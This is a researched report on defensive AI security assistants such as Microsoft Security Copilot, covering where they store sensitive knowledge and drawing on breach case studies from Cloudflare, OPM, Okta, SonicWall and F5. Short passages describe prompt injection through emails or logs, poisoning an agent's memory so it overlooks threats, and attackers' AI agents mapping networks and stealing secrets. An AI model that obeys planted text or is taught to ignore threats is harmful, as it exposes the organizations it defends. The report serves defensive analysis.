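# Defensive AI assistants as concentrated stores of an organization's most sensitive knowledge

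## What does a defensive AI assistant know, and where does it keep it?

A security operations team watches an organization's computers, accounts and networks for signs of intrusion, investigates warnings, and responds to real attacks. Many organizations call the team a security operations center, or SOC. Its analysts spend much of the day on alerts, such as a login from a country where the organization has no staff, an odd attachment, or a program that suddenly starts copying files. For each alert, they have to find out which machine and person it concerns, whether the same thing happened elsewhere, and what to do about it. The answers are usually spread across several systems.

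A defensive AI assistant is a language-model system that does part of a security analyst's work. The analyst asks a question in ordinary English, and the system fetches the relevant records, summarizes them and suggests what to do next. To do this, it must be able to read what the organization knows about its own protection, including how its systems fit together, which flaws haven't been fixed, where the credentials are and who uses them, and what the team plans to do in an emergency. This is the organization's defensive knowledge, and it would also be useful to an intruder.

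Putting an organization's defensive knowledge behind one assistant may create a single point of compromise, meaning one system whose breach exposes most of what the organization needs to keep secret. Whether it does depends partly on the alternative, because the same knowledge is already spread across wikis, ticket systems, log stores and people's inboxes, some of which are poorly secured. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1*, a guide for companies that adopt AI tools, recommends trusting AI only with "information you could afford to expose." That rule is workable for a tool that drafts sales emails, but it would leave a security assistant with very little to work with.

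### How Microsoft Security Copilot works

Microsoft Security Copilot is a useful example because Microsoft documents it in some detail. Analysts can open it on its own website or from a panel inside Microsoft's other security products. It summarizes incidents, explains suspicious scripts, writes search queries and drafts reports. Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) announced that it would come with Microsoft 365 E5, a subscription package for businesses, so some security teams may now have the assistant without having sought it out.

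Security Copilot has no information about a customer's network until someone connects it to other systems. It gets that information through connectors, which Microsoft calls plugins, that let an assistant read from or act in another system. Microsoft's *Describe Security Copilot plugins* covers connectors to the company's own products, such as Defender XDR (which handles alerts from computers, email and user accounts) and Sentinel (which gathers and searches security logs). Security Copilot also connects to Entra, Microsoft's system for accounts and sign-ins; Intune, its system for managing devices; and outside services such as ServiceNow, where many companies track IT tickets, and Splunk, which also stores logs.

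Every connector must authenticate to the service it reaches. Microsoft's own products generally accept the analyst's sign-in, so the assistant acts on the analyst's behalf, and the analyst's existing roles determine which connectors are available. Requirements for outside services vary, but they often include an API key. An API key is a type of access token, a string that lets software into a system without a password, and anyone who holds it can use it.

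Security Copilot also includes agents, programs that use the model to carry out multi-step tasks, sometimes unattended. An agent needs an identity too. Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* offers a choice between an identity created for the agent and an existing person's account, and recommends the first. Such an identity works like a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Service accounts often have broad access because narrowing it takes work and a program stops when it lacks a permission.

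### One question, from prompt to answer

Suppose a software maker announces a serious flaw in one of its server programs, and an analyst types, "Which servers are still exposed to this flaw, and who can log in to them?" Based on Microsoft's general description of the route a prompt takes, this one would be handled roughly as follows.

Before the prompt reaches the language model, Security Copilot gathers relevant material through connectors and adds it to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Published vulnerability notices list the versions of the program that have the flaw. To find the servers, a connector to Defender translates the question into KQL, the query language of Microsoft's security products, and can run the query automatically to get a list of machines. For the logins, the assistant needs Entra's records of accounts and groups, and perhaps the sign-in logs in Sentinel,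 which show who has actually used those machines. Sentinel requires its own role in addition to the one for Security Copilot, so an analyst without the Sentinel role would get a less complete answer.

Live systems leave out much of what people know. A page on the team's wiki might explain, for example, that a patch breaks an old payroll program, so two servers will go without it until spring. The assistant can find that page through retrieval, which means searching a document store for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input before the model answers. The search uses an index, a searchable copy of the documents cut into passages. The index stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so a search for "servers we decided not to patch" can find a page titled "Payroll exceptions." Microsoft's *Describe knowledge base connections*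 explains how a customer can attach such an index from Azure AI Search, Microsoft's document search service. The search runs only if the analyst mentions the service by name in the prompt.

The model then receives the question, the query results and the retrieved passages as one long text, and writes an answer. Security Copilot may call connectors again to fill out the draft. The final answer might list twelve servers, note that the team does not plan to fix two of them before spring, and name everyone who can log in to each, along with a backup program's service account that can log in to all twelve.

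That paragraph did not exist anywhere in the company a minute earlier, and the service now keeps it. The customer data that Microsoft stores includes prompts, the information fetched to answer them, and the answers.

### Six places where knowledge or reach can sit

An assistant built this way can keep knowledge, or the authority to retrieve it, in six places: the index with its embeddings, the connectors and their tokens, stored conversations and memory, the system prompt, files uploaded for a task, and the model's weights. An organization's options after a theft differ greatly among them. Deleting the data prevents further theft but doesn't affect the copy already taken. Replacing the data, where possible, is better because the stolen copy then goes out of date. A company can replace a password in a minute, but changing its network layout might take years.

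The index is the largest store of readable text. Microsoft suggests filling it with wikis, policy documents, investigation and response procedures, and historical data, and gives a sample prompt for finding the steps to follow after a user repeatedly fails to sign in. The index Microsoft has customers set up stores each passage's text alongside its embedding, so a thief could read the text without decoding anything. An API key gives access to the index. After a theft, the team can cut off access by changing the key, deleting the index and building a new one from the original documents. But the stolen procedures will still describe how the team responds to attacks until the team changes those procedures.

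Connectors hold tokens, not documents. If a thief steals the tokens, credential rotation works very well: the team replaces passwords, keys and tokens so that stolen copies stop working. To do this, the team has to know which tokens the assistant held and change each one at the service that issued it. Rotation cannot take back anything the thief read before the tokens were changed.

Deleting a stored conversation does not remove it immediately. Security Copilot keeps conversations until the customer asks for deletion or stops using the product. According to Microsoft, when a user deletes a single session, the service marks the data as deleted but removes it from the live database only after 30 days. Backups expire after four days. The deletion does not affect the logs, which also contain session data and last up to 90 days. A team that deletes its most sensitive sessions on the day it learns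 of a break-in may therefore still have copies in the service's logs weeks later. In these sessions, the assistant has also already done the reading that an intruder would otherwise have to do, as with the twelve servers.

Agents also keep a memory of corrections from staff. Microsoft gives the example of an analyst who tells the phishing agent not to flag emails from the company's HR training vendor unless a link leads to malware. The instruction is sensible, but it also records which sender's emails the agent usually won't flag. Administrators can view, edit and delete such entries, and if one leaks they can change the rule so that the stolen version is out of date. They can also limit who may add entries, because anyone who can do so can teach the agent to overlook threats.

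The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. For agents in Security Copilot, the nearest equivalent that Microsoft documents is the manifest, a file that sets an agent's identity, tools and operating logic. Neither should contain secrets, though a hurried developer may paste a password into one. Both are easy to rewrite. The model receives its standing instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved material together, and does not reliably distinguish between them. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. An email or a log entry can carry such text, and outsiders have already used this method against real assistants.

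Uploaded files look like the best-contained of the six. Security Copilot accepts files of up to 3 MB, with a limit of 20 MB per user, which is thousands of pages of plain text. Only the account that uploaded a file can use it, and clicking the trash icon deletes it. However, Microsoft's *Add a source by uploading a file (Preview)* states that the files are stored in the Security Copilot service, outside the customer's tenant (the walled-off part of Microsoft's cloud that the customer controls). The service also stores what it fetched to produce each answer, so deleting a file probably leaves behind any passages the assistant took from it.

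The remaining place to look is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Security Copilot runs on OpenAI models that Microsoft does not train on customer data, so the organization's knowledge reaches them only through the prompt. Microsoft's privacy page, in a version that still uses the product's former name, describes a separate data-sharing setting that lets Microsoft use customer data to develop its own security models on top of OpenAI's. The setting is on by default, but customers can turn it off. The page gives both 30 days and 180 days as the limit for deleting data shared before a customer does so.

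If an organization does train a model on its internal documents, the weights are the hardest of the six places to clean up, because nobody can reliably remove a single document from them afterward. The organization has to retrain without the document or retire the model, and a thief who copied the weights keeps whatever they contain. How much they contain depends on memorization, which is when a model retains particular training text well enough to reproduce it.

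### Copies, reach and combination

An assistant can concentrate defensive knowledge by gathering copies in one place, by having permission to access many systems, and by combining scattered facts into one answer. People worry most about the copies, probably because a thief can steal them in full. These copies include the index, the conversations, the uploaded files and any specially trained weights.

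Vendors are also gathering more of the data behind these assistants. Microsoft has turned Sentinel into a single store of security data, embeddings and a map of relationships for AI agents to use. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview of 90 days of built-in storage for Defender data, on a platform that human analysts and agents share.

An assistant's access depends on the identity it runs under. When Security Copilot answers an analyst, it runs its queries with that analyst's privileges and no others. (How well such limits hold up in practice is a separate question.) An agent with its own identity has whatever access an administrator gave it, which could easily be more than any one analyst has if the agent must follow an attack from an email to a laptop to a cloud server.

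Defensive AI assistants are sold on their ability to combine information from many systems. Microsoft Perception, a team of coordinated agents that Microsoft sells alongside Security Copilot, went on general sale in November 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), one of its agents reasons across computers, identities, email and cloud resources to reconstruct how an attack unfolded and what it compromised. Its "red" agents look for possible paths into the customer's systems and check that they work. An intruder would otherwise have to find those paths alone, leaving signs that defenders could detect.

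An assistant could work without storing any of the organization's data. It would have no index, history or uploads, and no training on internal documents. For each question it would sign in as the analyst, query the live systems, write the answer and keep nothing. Someone who stole its disks would get nothing of interest, but someone who took over the analyst's account could ask about the twelve servers and read the answer a minute later. The assistant would still have its reach, because the live systems accept the analyst's sign-in, and it would still combine information afresh for each question. Deleting stored data, the obvious precaution, would remove neither ability.

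This intruder already had the analyst's account and could have queried the same systems by hand, so the assistant gave them no new permissions. It did save them the effort of learning which systems exist, writing the queries, matching machine names to accounts, and finding the wiki page about payroll. The benefit depends on the intruder and is probably shrinking, because attackers have AI of their own. Microsoft reports that a phishing campaign took about fourteen days a year ago, while a recent counterpart took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. An intruder with tools like that may have little need for the defenders' model to do the reasoning, but the assistant's working connections to every system, already set up and signed in, would still save a good deal of time.

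## What does an intruder gain from an organization's defensive knowledge?

Intruders sought defensive knowledge well before AI assistants could read it. Several victims and government agencies have published accounts of which documents an intruder opened and what the intruder did afterward. These accounts can be used to estimate what an intruder would gain from an assistant that reads the same documents. In the best-documented case, the intruder learned a great deal about the company's network but never got into it.

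### Cloudflare, November 2023

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. On November 23, 2023, its security team found an intruder in its internal wiki, ticket system and source code store, all of which ran on Atlassian software. Three Cloudflare executives, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, gave an unusually exact account of the intrusion in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. They believe the attacker worked for a government and wanted lasting, widespread access to Cloudflare's network.

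The intruder used four credentials stolen a month earlier from Okta, which manages sign-ins for other businesses. Cloudflare meant to change the thousands of credentials exposed in that breach, but it left these four unchanged because staff wrongly believed they were unused. One was a service token for Moveworks that gave remote access to the Atlassian system. Another belonged to Smartsheet, a work-planning application, and had administrator rights over the tickets. The remaining two gave access to the source code store and to an Amazon cloud environment with no route to the main network.

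The token that got the intruder through Cloudflare's gateway was issued for Moveworks, an AI support assistant. In Microsoft's *More finding, less seeking* (2023), an interview published eight months before the intrusion, Moveworks' technology chief described a chatbot built on large language models that handles employees' requests for help and connects to the rest of an employer's software. The company's chief executive, Shah (2025), says in *Moveworks Acquired by ServiceNow* that the assistant can connect to hundreds of systems. Prince and colleagues describe the intruder using the token but not questioning the chatbot, and they stress that Moveworks did nothing wrong.

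On November 14 the intruder tried and failed to sign in to Cloudflare's Okta service and its dashboard. The next day the intruder used the Moveworks token and the Smartsheet account to get into the wiki and the tickets. They searched the wiki for terms such as "remote access," "secret," "client-secret" and "token," and for "openconnect" and "cloudflared," two programs that make remote connections. The intruder opened 202 of the 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of the 2,059,357 tickets. Those 36 tickets dealt with unfixed flaws, changing secrets, ways around the second login check, network access, and Cloudflare's own response to the Okta breach, and the intruder appeared to have no interest in customer data.

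An alarm for bulk downloads would probably have missed the intruder, since 238 documents is a normal amount of reading for a new employee. The intruder also created an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare shut off the Smartsheet account.

A week later, the intruder installed a remote-control tool on Cloudflare's Atlassian server, looked at 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories, and packed 76 of them into archives. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the archives left the server, so it treated all 76 as stolen. Almost all of them concerned backups, the configuration of the global network, remote access, or how the company manages identities and its cloud systems.

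Even with all this, the intruder could not get any further. Attempts on the systems for internal metrics, network configuration, software builds, alerts and releases all failed. So did an attempt on a console server in a São Paulo data center that had not yet opened, even though Cloudflare had left an access rule there unenforced. Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys, which are small physical devices that employees need to sign in. Reading a wiki page about remote access does not give an intruder one of those keys. On the afternoon of November 23 the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group, which set off an automatic alert two minutes later, and staff disabled the account within 35 minutes of the alert. The last trace of the intruder dates from the following morning.

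This is the victim's own account, though the security company CrowdStrike investigated separately and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. The documents did not get the intruder into the separated network in the eight days between first reading the wiki and being caught, but that is too short a time to judge what a patient government might have done with them over several years.

Cloudflare clearly took that possibility seriously. It changed all of its production credentials, more than 5,000, ran forensic checks on 4,893 systems, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers, who found nothing, and then replaced it anyway. Much of the technical staff worked on the recovery from November 27 until January 5. Some of that work was to ensure that no hidden access remained, but the stated aim was to stop the attacker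 from using technical information about the network to get back in.

### Reading the defenders' plans and messages

Cloudflare's intruder read about the response to an earlier breach. Other groups have followed the response to their own break-ins as it happened.

Scattered Spider is a criminal group that breaks into large companies, often by phoning their IT help desks and pretending to be an employee. CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025) is a joint advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in three other countries. According to the advisory, members of the group often search a victim's Slack, Teams and email for conversations about the intrusion, and frequently join the victim's incident response calls. The agencies think the group does this to learn how the security team is hunting for it and to find new ways in as the defenses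 change. Sometimes the callers create new accounts in the victim's systems and back them with fake social media profiles to make their identities plausible.

The same group collects ordinary procedures. Its members first call the help desk to learn the steps it follows to reset a password. They then gather details about a particular employee and call again to persuade the help desk to reset that employee's password or move the second login check to a device the group controls. Once inside, they look for documents on where the company stores credentials and how to set up remote access. Most companies wouldn't class a help desk checklist as secret, and it is the sort of document they would load into an assistant.

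In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group, guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account and used the account's permissions to read a small share of corporate email, including messages of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January that the intruders were at first looking for information about Midnight Blizzard itself. An intelligence service that learns what its pursuers know can drop the tools and accounts they have recognized and keep using the rest.

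By March, Microsoft (2024) had evidence that the group was using information from the mailboxes to gain, or try to gain, access to source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying out secrets it had found in the email, including some that customers had sent to Microsoft. The company warned that the group might be building up "a picture of areas to attack." The group also took US government agencies' correspondence, according to CISA's *Mitigating the Significant Risk From Nation-State Compromise of Microsoft Corporate Email System* (2024).

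These intruders had to search chat, email and calls separately and guess which mailboxes mattered. An assistant that summarizes incidents for the security team brings that material together. Anyone who could question it during an investigation could ask every hour whether the team had noticed anything odd about a given account.

### Manuals before a larger theft

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, held the background investigations of people who had applied for security clearances. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), OPM learned in March 2014 that someone had broken into its network and decided to watch the intruder for a while. During that time the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that the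 documents would give an attacker "more familiarity with how the systems are architected," and that some might contain account names, machine names or network addresses.

On May 7, 2014, an intruder signed in to the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) network with credentials issued to a contractor for background investigations. On May 27 OPM expelled an intruder it had been watching but did not notice the foothold gained on May 7. Intruders took background files in July and August, personnel records in December, and fingerprints in March 2015. The *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a summary by the office that oversees US intelligence agencies (ODNI), puts the losses at background information on 21.5 million people, 4.2 million personnel files and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

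The committee's staff concluded that the manuals and other papers "essentially provided a roadmap" to OPM's systems and key users, as quoted in Krebs on Security (2016). It is harder to say how much this roadmap mattered. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) officially finds only that the 2014 and 2015 breaches were "likely connected and possibly coordinated." The committee's timeline traces the first activity behind the larger theft to December 2013, three months before OPM learned that anyone was copying its documents. The attackers were therefore already at work, and they got in on May 7 with a working login. The manuals may have saved them time and mistakes once they were inside, but nobody has shown that the theft depended on them.

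OPM seems to have underestimated the value of the documents. When the press reported the first breach in July 2014, the agency admitted that it had lost material but said no personal information had been taken. It did not mention that the material concerned the background investigation systems. Intruders were stealing the personal information that same summer.

### What a victim can replace and what it cannot

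Credentials are the part of defensive knowledge that a victim can most easily make worthless, so an intruder may have to steal them repeatedly. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, breaks into American utilities, communications companies and transport systems. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes how the group copies the file that holds the account names and scrambled passwords for a victim's whole Windows network, then returns for a new copy. At one victim it probably copied the file from three servers over four years, and at another it took the file twice in nine months. CISA and its partner agencies believe the group does this to keep its stolen accounts current. In some networks it has kept a foothold for at least five years.

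A thief has much less reason to come back for a diagram, since a utility isn't going to rebuild a substation because someone has the drawings. In one confirmed case, Volt Typhoon took drawings and documentation of industrial equipment from a file server, including the computers that monitor and control physical machinery and the relays and switchgear that protect and switch electrical circuits. The agencies think the group is preparing to disrupt these systems in a future crisis. The advisory lists what to do after such an intrusion, including cutting the network off from the internet, resetting all user passwords, and checking the settings of network devices. It has no step for stolen diagrams, and it is hard to think of one beyond better protecting the equipment they depict.

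Staff habits are also hard to change. Volt Typhoon studies the normal behavior of a victim's staff, and in one case it exported the log of successful logins from a central Windows server. The agencies suspect this is why the group sometimes left stolen credentials unused outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd. Defensive assistants read the same kind of log because analysts need to know what normal activity looks like, so an assistant could state an administrator's usual hours in one sentence.

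Much defensive knowledge falls between these two extremes. A list of unfixed flaws loses its value as the team fixes them, though some flaws stay open for months for good reasons. A response plan takes a few weeks to rewrite, and people need longer to learn the new one. Messages about a live incident become outdated without any action by the defenders, but they are most valuable to the intruder in the days when their exposure does the defenders the most harm.

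Cloudflare's recovery suggests a way to deal with stolen knowledge that a victim can't replace. Because the company couldn't change how its network works within six weeks, it changed or checked the things that the stolen documents pointed to, on the principle that nothing the intruder had been able to access should stay in use. It was fairly relaxed about the stolen source code, having already published much of its code, and looked mainly for secrets and flaws in it. An organization whose defenses would hold even if it described them in public loses much less when someone steals the description. Few organizations have such defenses, and even Cloudflare spent six weeks on recovery rather than rely on its own.

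### What an assistant adds for an intruder with an employee's account

Microsoft (2026) described a group it calls Storm-2949, which took over employees' accounts by tricking them into approving password resets. The group then searched the organization's shared files by hand for documents on remote access and VPN settings, a task an assistant would make quicker. It once downloaded thousands of files in a single action, and it did the same from each account it had taken, probably because different employees could see different folders.

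This attack ended differently from Cloudflare's. Storm-2949 repeatedly failed to reach the company's main application. But the group had worked out where to look, and one of its stolen accounts happened to have owner rights over a store of secrets. In four minutes, the group changed the store's settings and read dozens of secrets. Microsoft believes these included the credentials that opened the application.

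An assistant saves an intruder with a stolen account the work of searching, but it doesn't expand the account's permissions. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) argues that this matters because most companies let employees see far more than they need, and the difficulty of finding things used to hide the problem. Intruders had to browse folders, search mailboxes for words like "password" and open documents one at a time. A workplace assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot answers a single request with a summary. The argument is plausible, though Varonis has an interest in it because it sells software that removes excess permissions.

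The intruder in the Cloudflare case had to guess search terms, open each page and work out how the pieces fitted together. An intruder could instead ask an assistant with access to the same tickets and wiki, "Which credentials from the Okta breach haven't we changed yet?" If the assistant could compare the list of exposed credentials with the record of changes, it might return the four that everyone had overlooked. A keyword search would not have found them, because no single page listed them. A Cloudflare employee could have asked the same question in October, and a correct answer would have kept the intruder out.

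An assistant can also give a wrong answer, and an intruder who acts on it may set off an alarm. This gives the organization some protection, but less as the models improve.

An assistant also changes what investigators find afterward. Cloudflare could report that the intruder opened 36 tickets because its logs recorded each one. Varonis notes that when an assistant does the reading, a few queries replace dozens of file openings, and older monitoring rules may not recognize those queries. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), summarizing guidance that Microsoft published in June, writes that the records of what Copilot read during an incident are spread across three Microsoft products, and that defenders have lacked the tools to combine them. But where the service stores prompts, as Security Copilot does, investigators could learn more about the intruder's aims from those plain-English prompts than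 from a list of opened files.

Evidence that intruders already question their victims' assistants is weak. Varonis describes how such an attack would work and cites sales of stolen accounts, but it cites no intrusion in which an attacker questioned an assistant. The shortage of reported cases proves little, though, because gaps in record-keeping could easily keep a victim from noticing.

Investigators have better evidence of attackers using their own AI. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* covers a suspected ransomware operator who used the coding tool Claude Code in intrusions into six organizations in late June 2026, partly to identify their most important systems. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder at a water utility whose AI model researched the manufacturer's manuals, combined default passwords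 with ones specific to the victim, and tried them on a control system's login page. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no further sign that the intruder had reached the control network.

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which the attacker's AI agents mapped the victim's internal network, searched code repositories for passwords and took over the system that managed the victim's secrets, all in under ten hours. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks investigation team that published the account, estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. The attacker then used stolen cloud keys to run further work on the victim's AI service, at the victim's expense, but nothing in the account suggests that the attacker asked the service what it knew about the victim.

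The attacker also had the agents write an 80-page audit of the victim's security, covering dozens of weaknesses they had exploited. An intruder who can produce such an audit in a working day gains less from stealing the defenders' own, at least for facts that a scan of the network can reveal. A scan won't show which flaws the team has decided to fix later, or whether anyone has noticed the intruder yet. To learn those things, the intruder still has to read what the defenders wrote or ask an assistant that has read it.

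## What happened when security vendors holding customers' secrets were breached?

Other companies hold some of an organization's defensive knowledge. A firewall maker may keep a backup of the organization's firewall settings, and the company that runs its sign-ins may hold files that an administrator attached to a support request. If the organization uses an assistant that runs in a vendor's cloud, its stored conversations are there too. Such vendors resemble a large assistant because one system holds material that an intruder would otherwise have to collect from many places. There are few public accounts of theft from assistants, but intruders have broken into security vendors often enough to show what happens afterward.

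### Okta, 2023

The intruder who got into Cloudflare's wiki in November 2023 used credentials from a breach at Okta. Okta's support staff often ask customers who have trouble signing in for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website, so that they can reproduce the fault. Unless someone cleans the file first, it can contain a session token, which a website issues after sign-in so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. Anyone who loads the token into another browser can take over the session without a password or a second login check.

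In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023), Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, wrote that the intruder used a service account that could view and update support cases. An employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's password to that Google account. Okta thought the password was most likely exposed when someone compromised the Google account or one of the employee's own devices.

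Between September 28 and October 17, the intruder accessed files belonging to 134 Okta customers, fewer than 1% of the total, and used tokens from those files to hijack sessions at five of them. Three of the five identified themselves: Cloudflare, the password manager 1Password, and BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling administrators' accounts. In late November, Okta said the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used its support system.

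BeyondTrust published its own report in October 2023. One of its administrators uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request, and within 30 minutes an intruder was using the token from it. The first attempt failed because BeyondTrust allowed only company-managed devices to open the administrators' console. The intruder then used Okta's API to create an account with a name that suggested a backup service. BeyondTrust disabled the account.

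Customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. BeyondTrust reported it to Okta on October 2, but for two weeks Okta's investigators found no suspicious downloads in their logs. They were searching for the log entry created when someone opens a file from within a support case, but the intruder had opened files from a separate tab, which creates a different entry. Okta found the downloads only after BeyondTrust supplied an IP address that the intruder had used. Investigators could make the same mistake with documents that an intruder reads through an assistant.

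### SonicWall, 2025

SonicWall sells firewalls, which filter traffic between an organization's network and the internet. Many of its customers are small and medium-sized businesses. It also offered cloud backups of each firewall's settings, which a customer could load onto a new device if the old one failed. According to SonicWall, a backup is a full snapshot of the device's configuration, including credentials. TechRadar's *Marquis confirms data breach, point finger of blame at SonicWall firewall* lists network rules, access policies, remote access settings and logins for other services among the contents.

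SonicWall's explanation of how the intruder got in changed. In September it described a brute-force attack, or automated guessing. Its closing statement, *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience*, mentions an API call, a request from one program to another. A customer suing the company alleges that a code change in February 2025 let anyone who guessed a firewall's serial number download that firewall's backup, and that the serial numbers were predictable. Guessing serial numbers through an API would fit both descriptions, but SonicWall has not confirmed that this happened.

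On September 17, SonicWall at first said the intruder had accessed backups for fewer than 5% of its firewalls. On October 8, after an investigation with the security company Mandiant, it said the intruder had accessed the files of every customer that had used the backup service. The first figure is a share of all firewalls and the second covers only customers of the backup service, but news reports often compare them as if the breach had grown twentyfold. SonicWall's closing statement blamed a state-sponsored group without naming the country.

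SonicWall had protected the backup files with two layers of encryption. The firewall encrypted each password and key separately, and the cloud service encrypted the whole file again before storing it. When someone downloads a backup from the customer portal, the service removes the outer layer so that the firewall can read the file. If the intruder's API calls took the same route, the service removed that layer for the intruder too. The passwords and keys in the downloaded file are still encrypted, but the rest is only encoded, so anyone can read the general settings without a key. The encrypted storage that an assistant's vendor advertises has a similar limit, since it protects data from a thief who copies the disks but not from one who can get the service to answer requests.

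The passwords inside the files stayed encrypted. SonicWall used AES-256, a strong current method, for newer firewalls and 3DES, a much older one, for its sixth generation. It is hard to judge how much protection this gave, because a thief with the key could decrypt the passwords under either method. A replacement firewall can restore the backup, so the key can't exist only in the original device, and SonicWall did not say in its notice where else it is.

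SonicWall's customers had to do the repair work themselves. The company gave them a list of affected devices, starting with those that had services open to the internet, and told them to review every credential in use at or before the time of the backup. It released tools to help, but its support staff would only troubleshoot. Resetting credentials did not address the exposure of settings that were readable in the backups.

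Attacks on SonicWall's customers soon followed the theft, but they are difficult to connect to it. In mid-October the security company Huntress warned of a campaign against remote-access accounts on SonicWall firewalls. The attackers probably had working credentials. SecurityWeek's *State-Sponsored Hackers Stole SonicWall Cloud Backups in Recent Attack* reports that Huntress saw no apparent link between the campaign and the stolen backups.

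The most serious accusation comes from Marquis, a Texas company that handles marketing and compliance data for more than 700 banks and credit unions. Attackers broke into its network on August 14, 2025, and took names, Social Security numbers and account details belonging to 672,075 people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications*. Marquis at first blamed a flaw in its SonicWall firewall. teiss reports that Marquis changed its explanation in January 2026, after determining that the firewall had been fully up to date. Marquis sued SonicWall in February, alleging that the attackers used the stolen configuration data, including "scratch codes," the emergency passcodes that let a user past the second login check, according to *Marquis sues firewall provider SonicWall* (Whittaker, 2026).

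The dates neither support nor rule out this claim. The attack on Marquis came about three weeks before SonicWall noticed suspicious downloads, but SonicWall has not said when the intruder first had access, and Marquis blames a code change made six months earlier. The encryption is another difficulty because the attackers could have used the codes only if they were readable in the file or someone had decrypted them. SonicWall says its breach was unrelated to the ransomware group Akira, which was attacking its firewalls at the time. Some reports blame Akira for the Marquis attack, but no group has claimed responsibility.

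Today's General Counsel's *Marquis Ransomware Attack Spurs Litigation Against SonicWall, Class Actions* (2026) counts more than 36 class actions against Marquis, which wants SonicWall to contribute to any damages. The article also reports that Mandiant linked the Marquis attack to state-sponsored hackers, but this looks like a mix-up, because the finding SonicWall published concerns SonicWall's own breach. Marquis's lawsuit may settle the question if it forces SonicWall to disclose when the downloads began.

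### F5, 2025

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that large organizations use at the edge of their networks to distribute, filter and inspect traffic and control access. Its customers include more than 85% of the Fortune 500, according to TechCrunch's *Cyber giant F5 Networks says government hackers had 'long-term' access*. Like any software maker, F5 keeps source code and a record of flaws it has found but not yet fixed. It also ran an engineering knowledge platform where staff shared notes.

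In August 2025, F5 discovered that an intruder working for a government had long had access to some of its systems. It has not publicly said how the intruder got in or named the country. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that investigators attribute the break-in to UNC5221, a China-based espionage group, and that the group had been inside for more than a year. F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, conceded in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company's controls were "uneven."

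The intruder took part of the BIG-IP source code, information about undisclosed flaws, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers. F5 found no evidence that the intruder had reached its support case system or the system customers use to diagnose their devices. The customer details came from the knowledge platform, mainly from internal notes on customer interactions that staff used to troubleshoot and fix bugs. Any team that fills an assistant's index with useful notes may likewise copy customer or network details out of a well-guarded system into one that people think of as documentation.

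F5 disclosed the breach on October 15, after the US Justice Department ordered a delay on September 12, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *F5 Reveals Nation State Breach and Urges Immediate Patching*. The same day, CISA issued emergency directive 26-01, which required federal civilian agencies to list their F5 products, check whether outsiders could reach the management pages, and install the updates. The deadline was October 22 for the main products and October 31 for the rest. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's reasoning that the source code could give the intruder "a technical advantage" in attacking F5's products.

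F5 released fixes on the same day. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* counts 45 flaws disclosed in that quarter's notice, up from six in the previous one, and suggests this was because F5 was hurrying to fix as many as it could before the intruder used them. A week later, customers had downloaded the new versions 24,000 times.

At that point F5 said it knew of no attack that used the flaws in the stolen files, and of no undisclosed flaw that would let an outsider run commands on its products. Later findings cast doubt on both statements. The October notice included CVE-2025-53521, a flaw in the part of BIG-IP that controls access, which F5 had described as a way to crash the device. In March 2026, F5 reclassified it based on new information. SecurityWeek's *F5 BIG-IP DoS Flaw Upgraded to Critical RCE* reports that attackers could use the flaw to take control of the device without logging in, and were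 already doing so. CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

F5 has not said who the attackers were. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Cyber Intel Brief*, written for the threat-monitoring company Dataminr, calls a link to the 2025 theft "highly likely." The suspicion is reasonable because F5 had said the October updates fixed high-severity flaws described in the stolen files, and it had rated this one high. But anyone can compare a program before and after an update to work out what was repaired, so a different group could have found the flaw without the files. The October fix worked against the more serious attack and protected customers that had installed it in time, but those that put it off because they had read about a flaw that only crashed the device were left vulnerable.

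### Lists of unfixed flaws

Unit 42 points out that a list of known flaws saves an attacker the time usually needed to find one in stolen source code. The list is most useful before the fixes come out. For F5, that period lasted at least two months, from the discovery of the breach in August to the release of the fixes in October, and probably longer, since the intruder was inside before August.

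AI tools now produce far longer lists of software flaws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The second figure is more than a hundred times the number in F5's emergency release.

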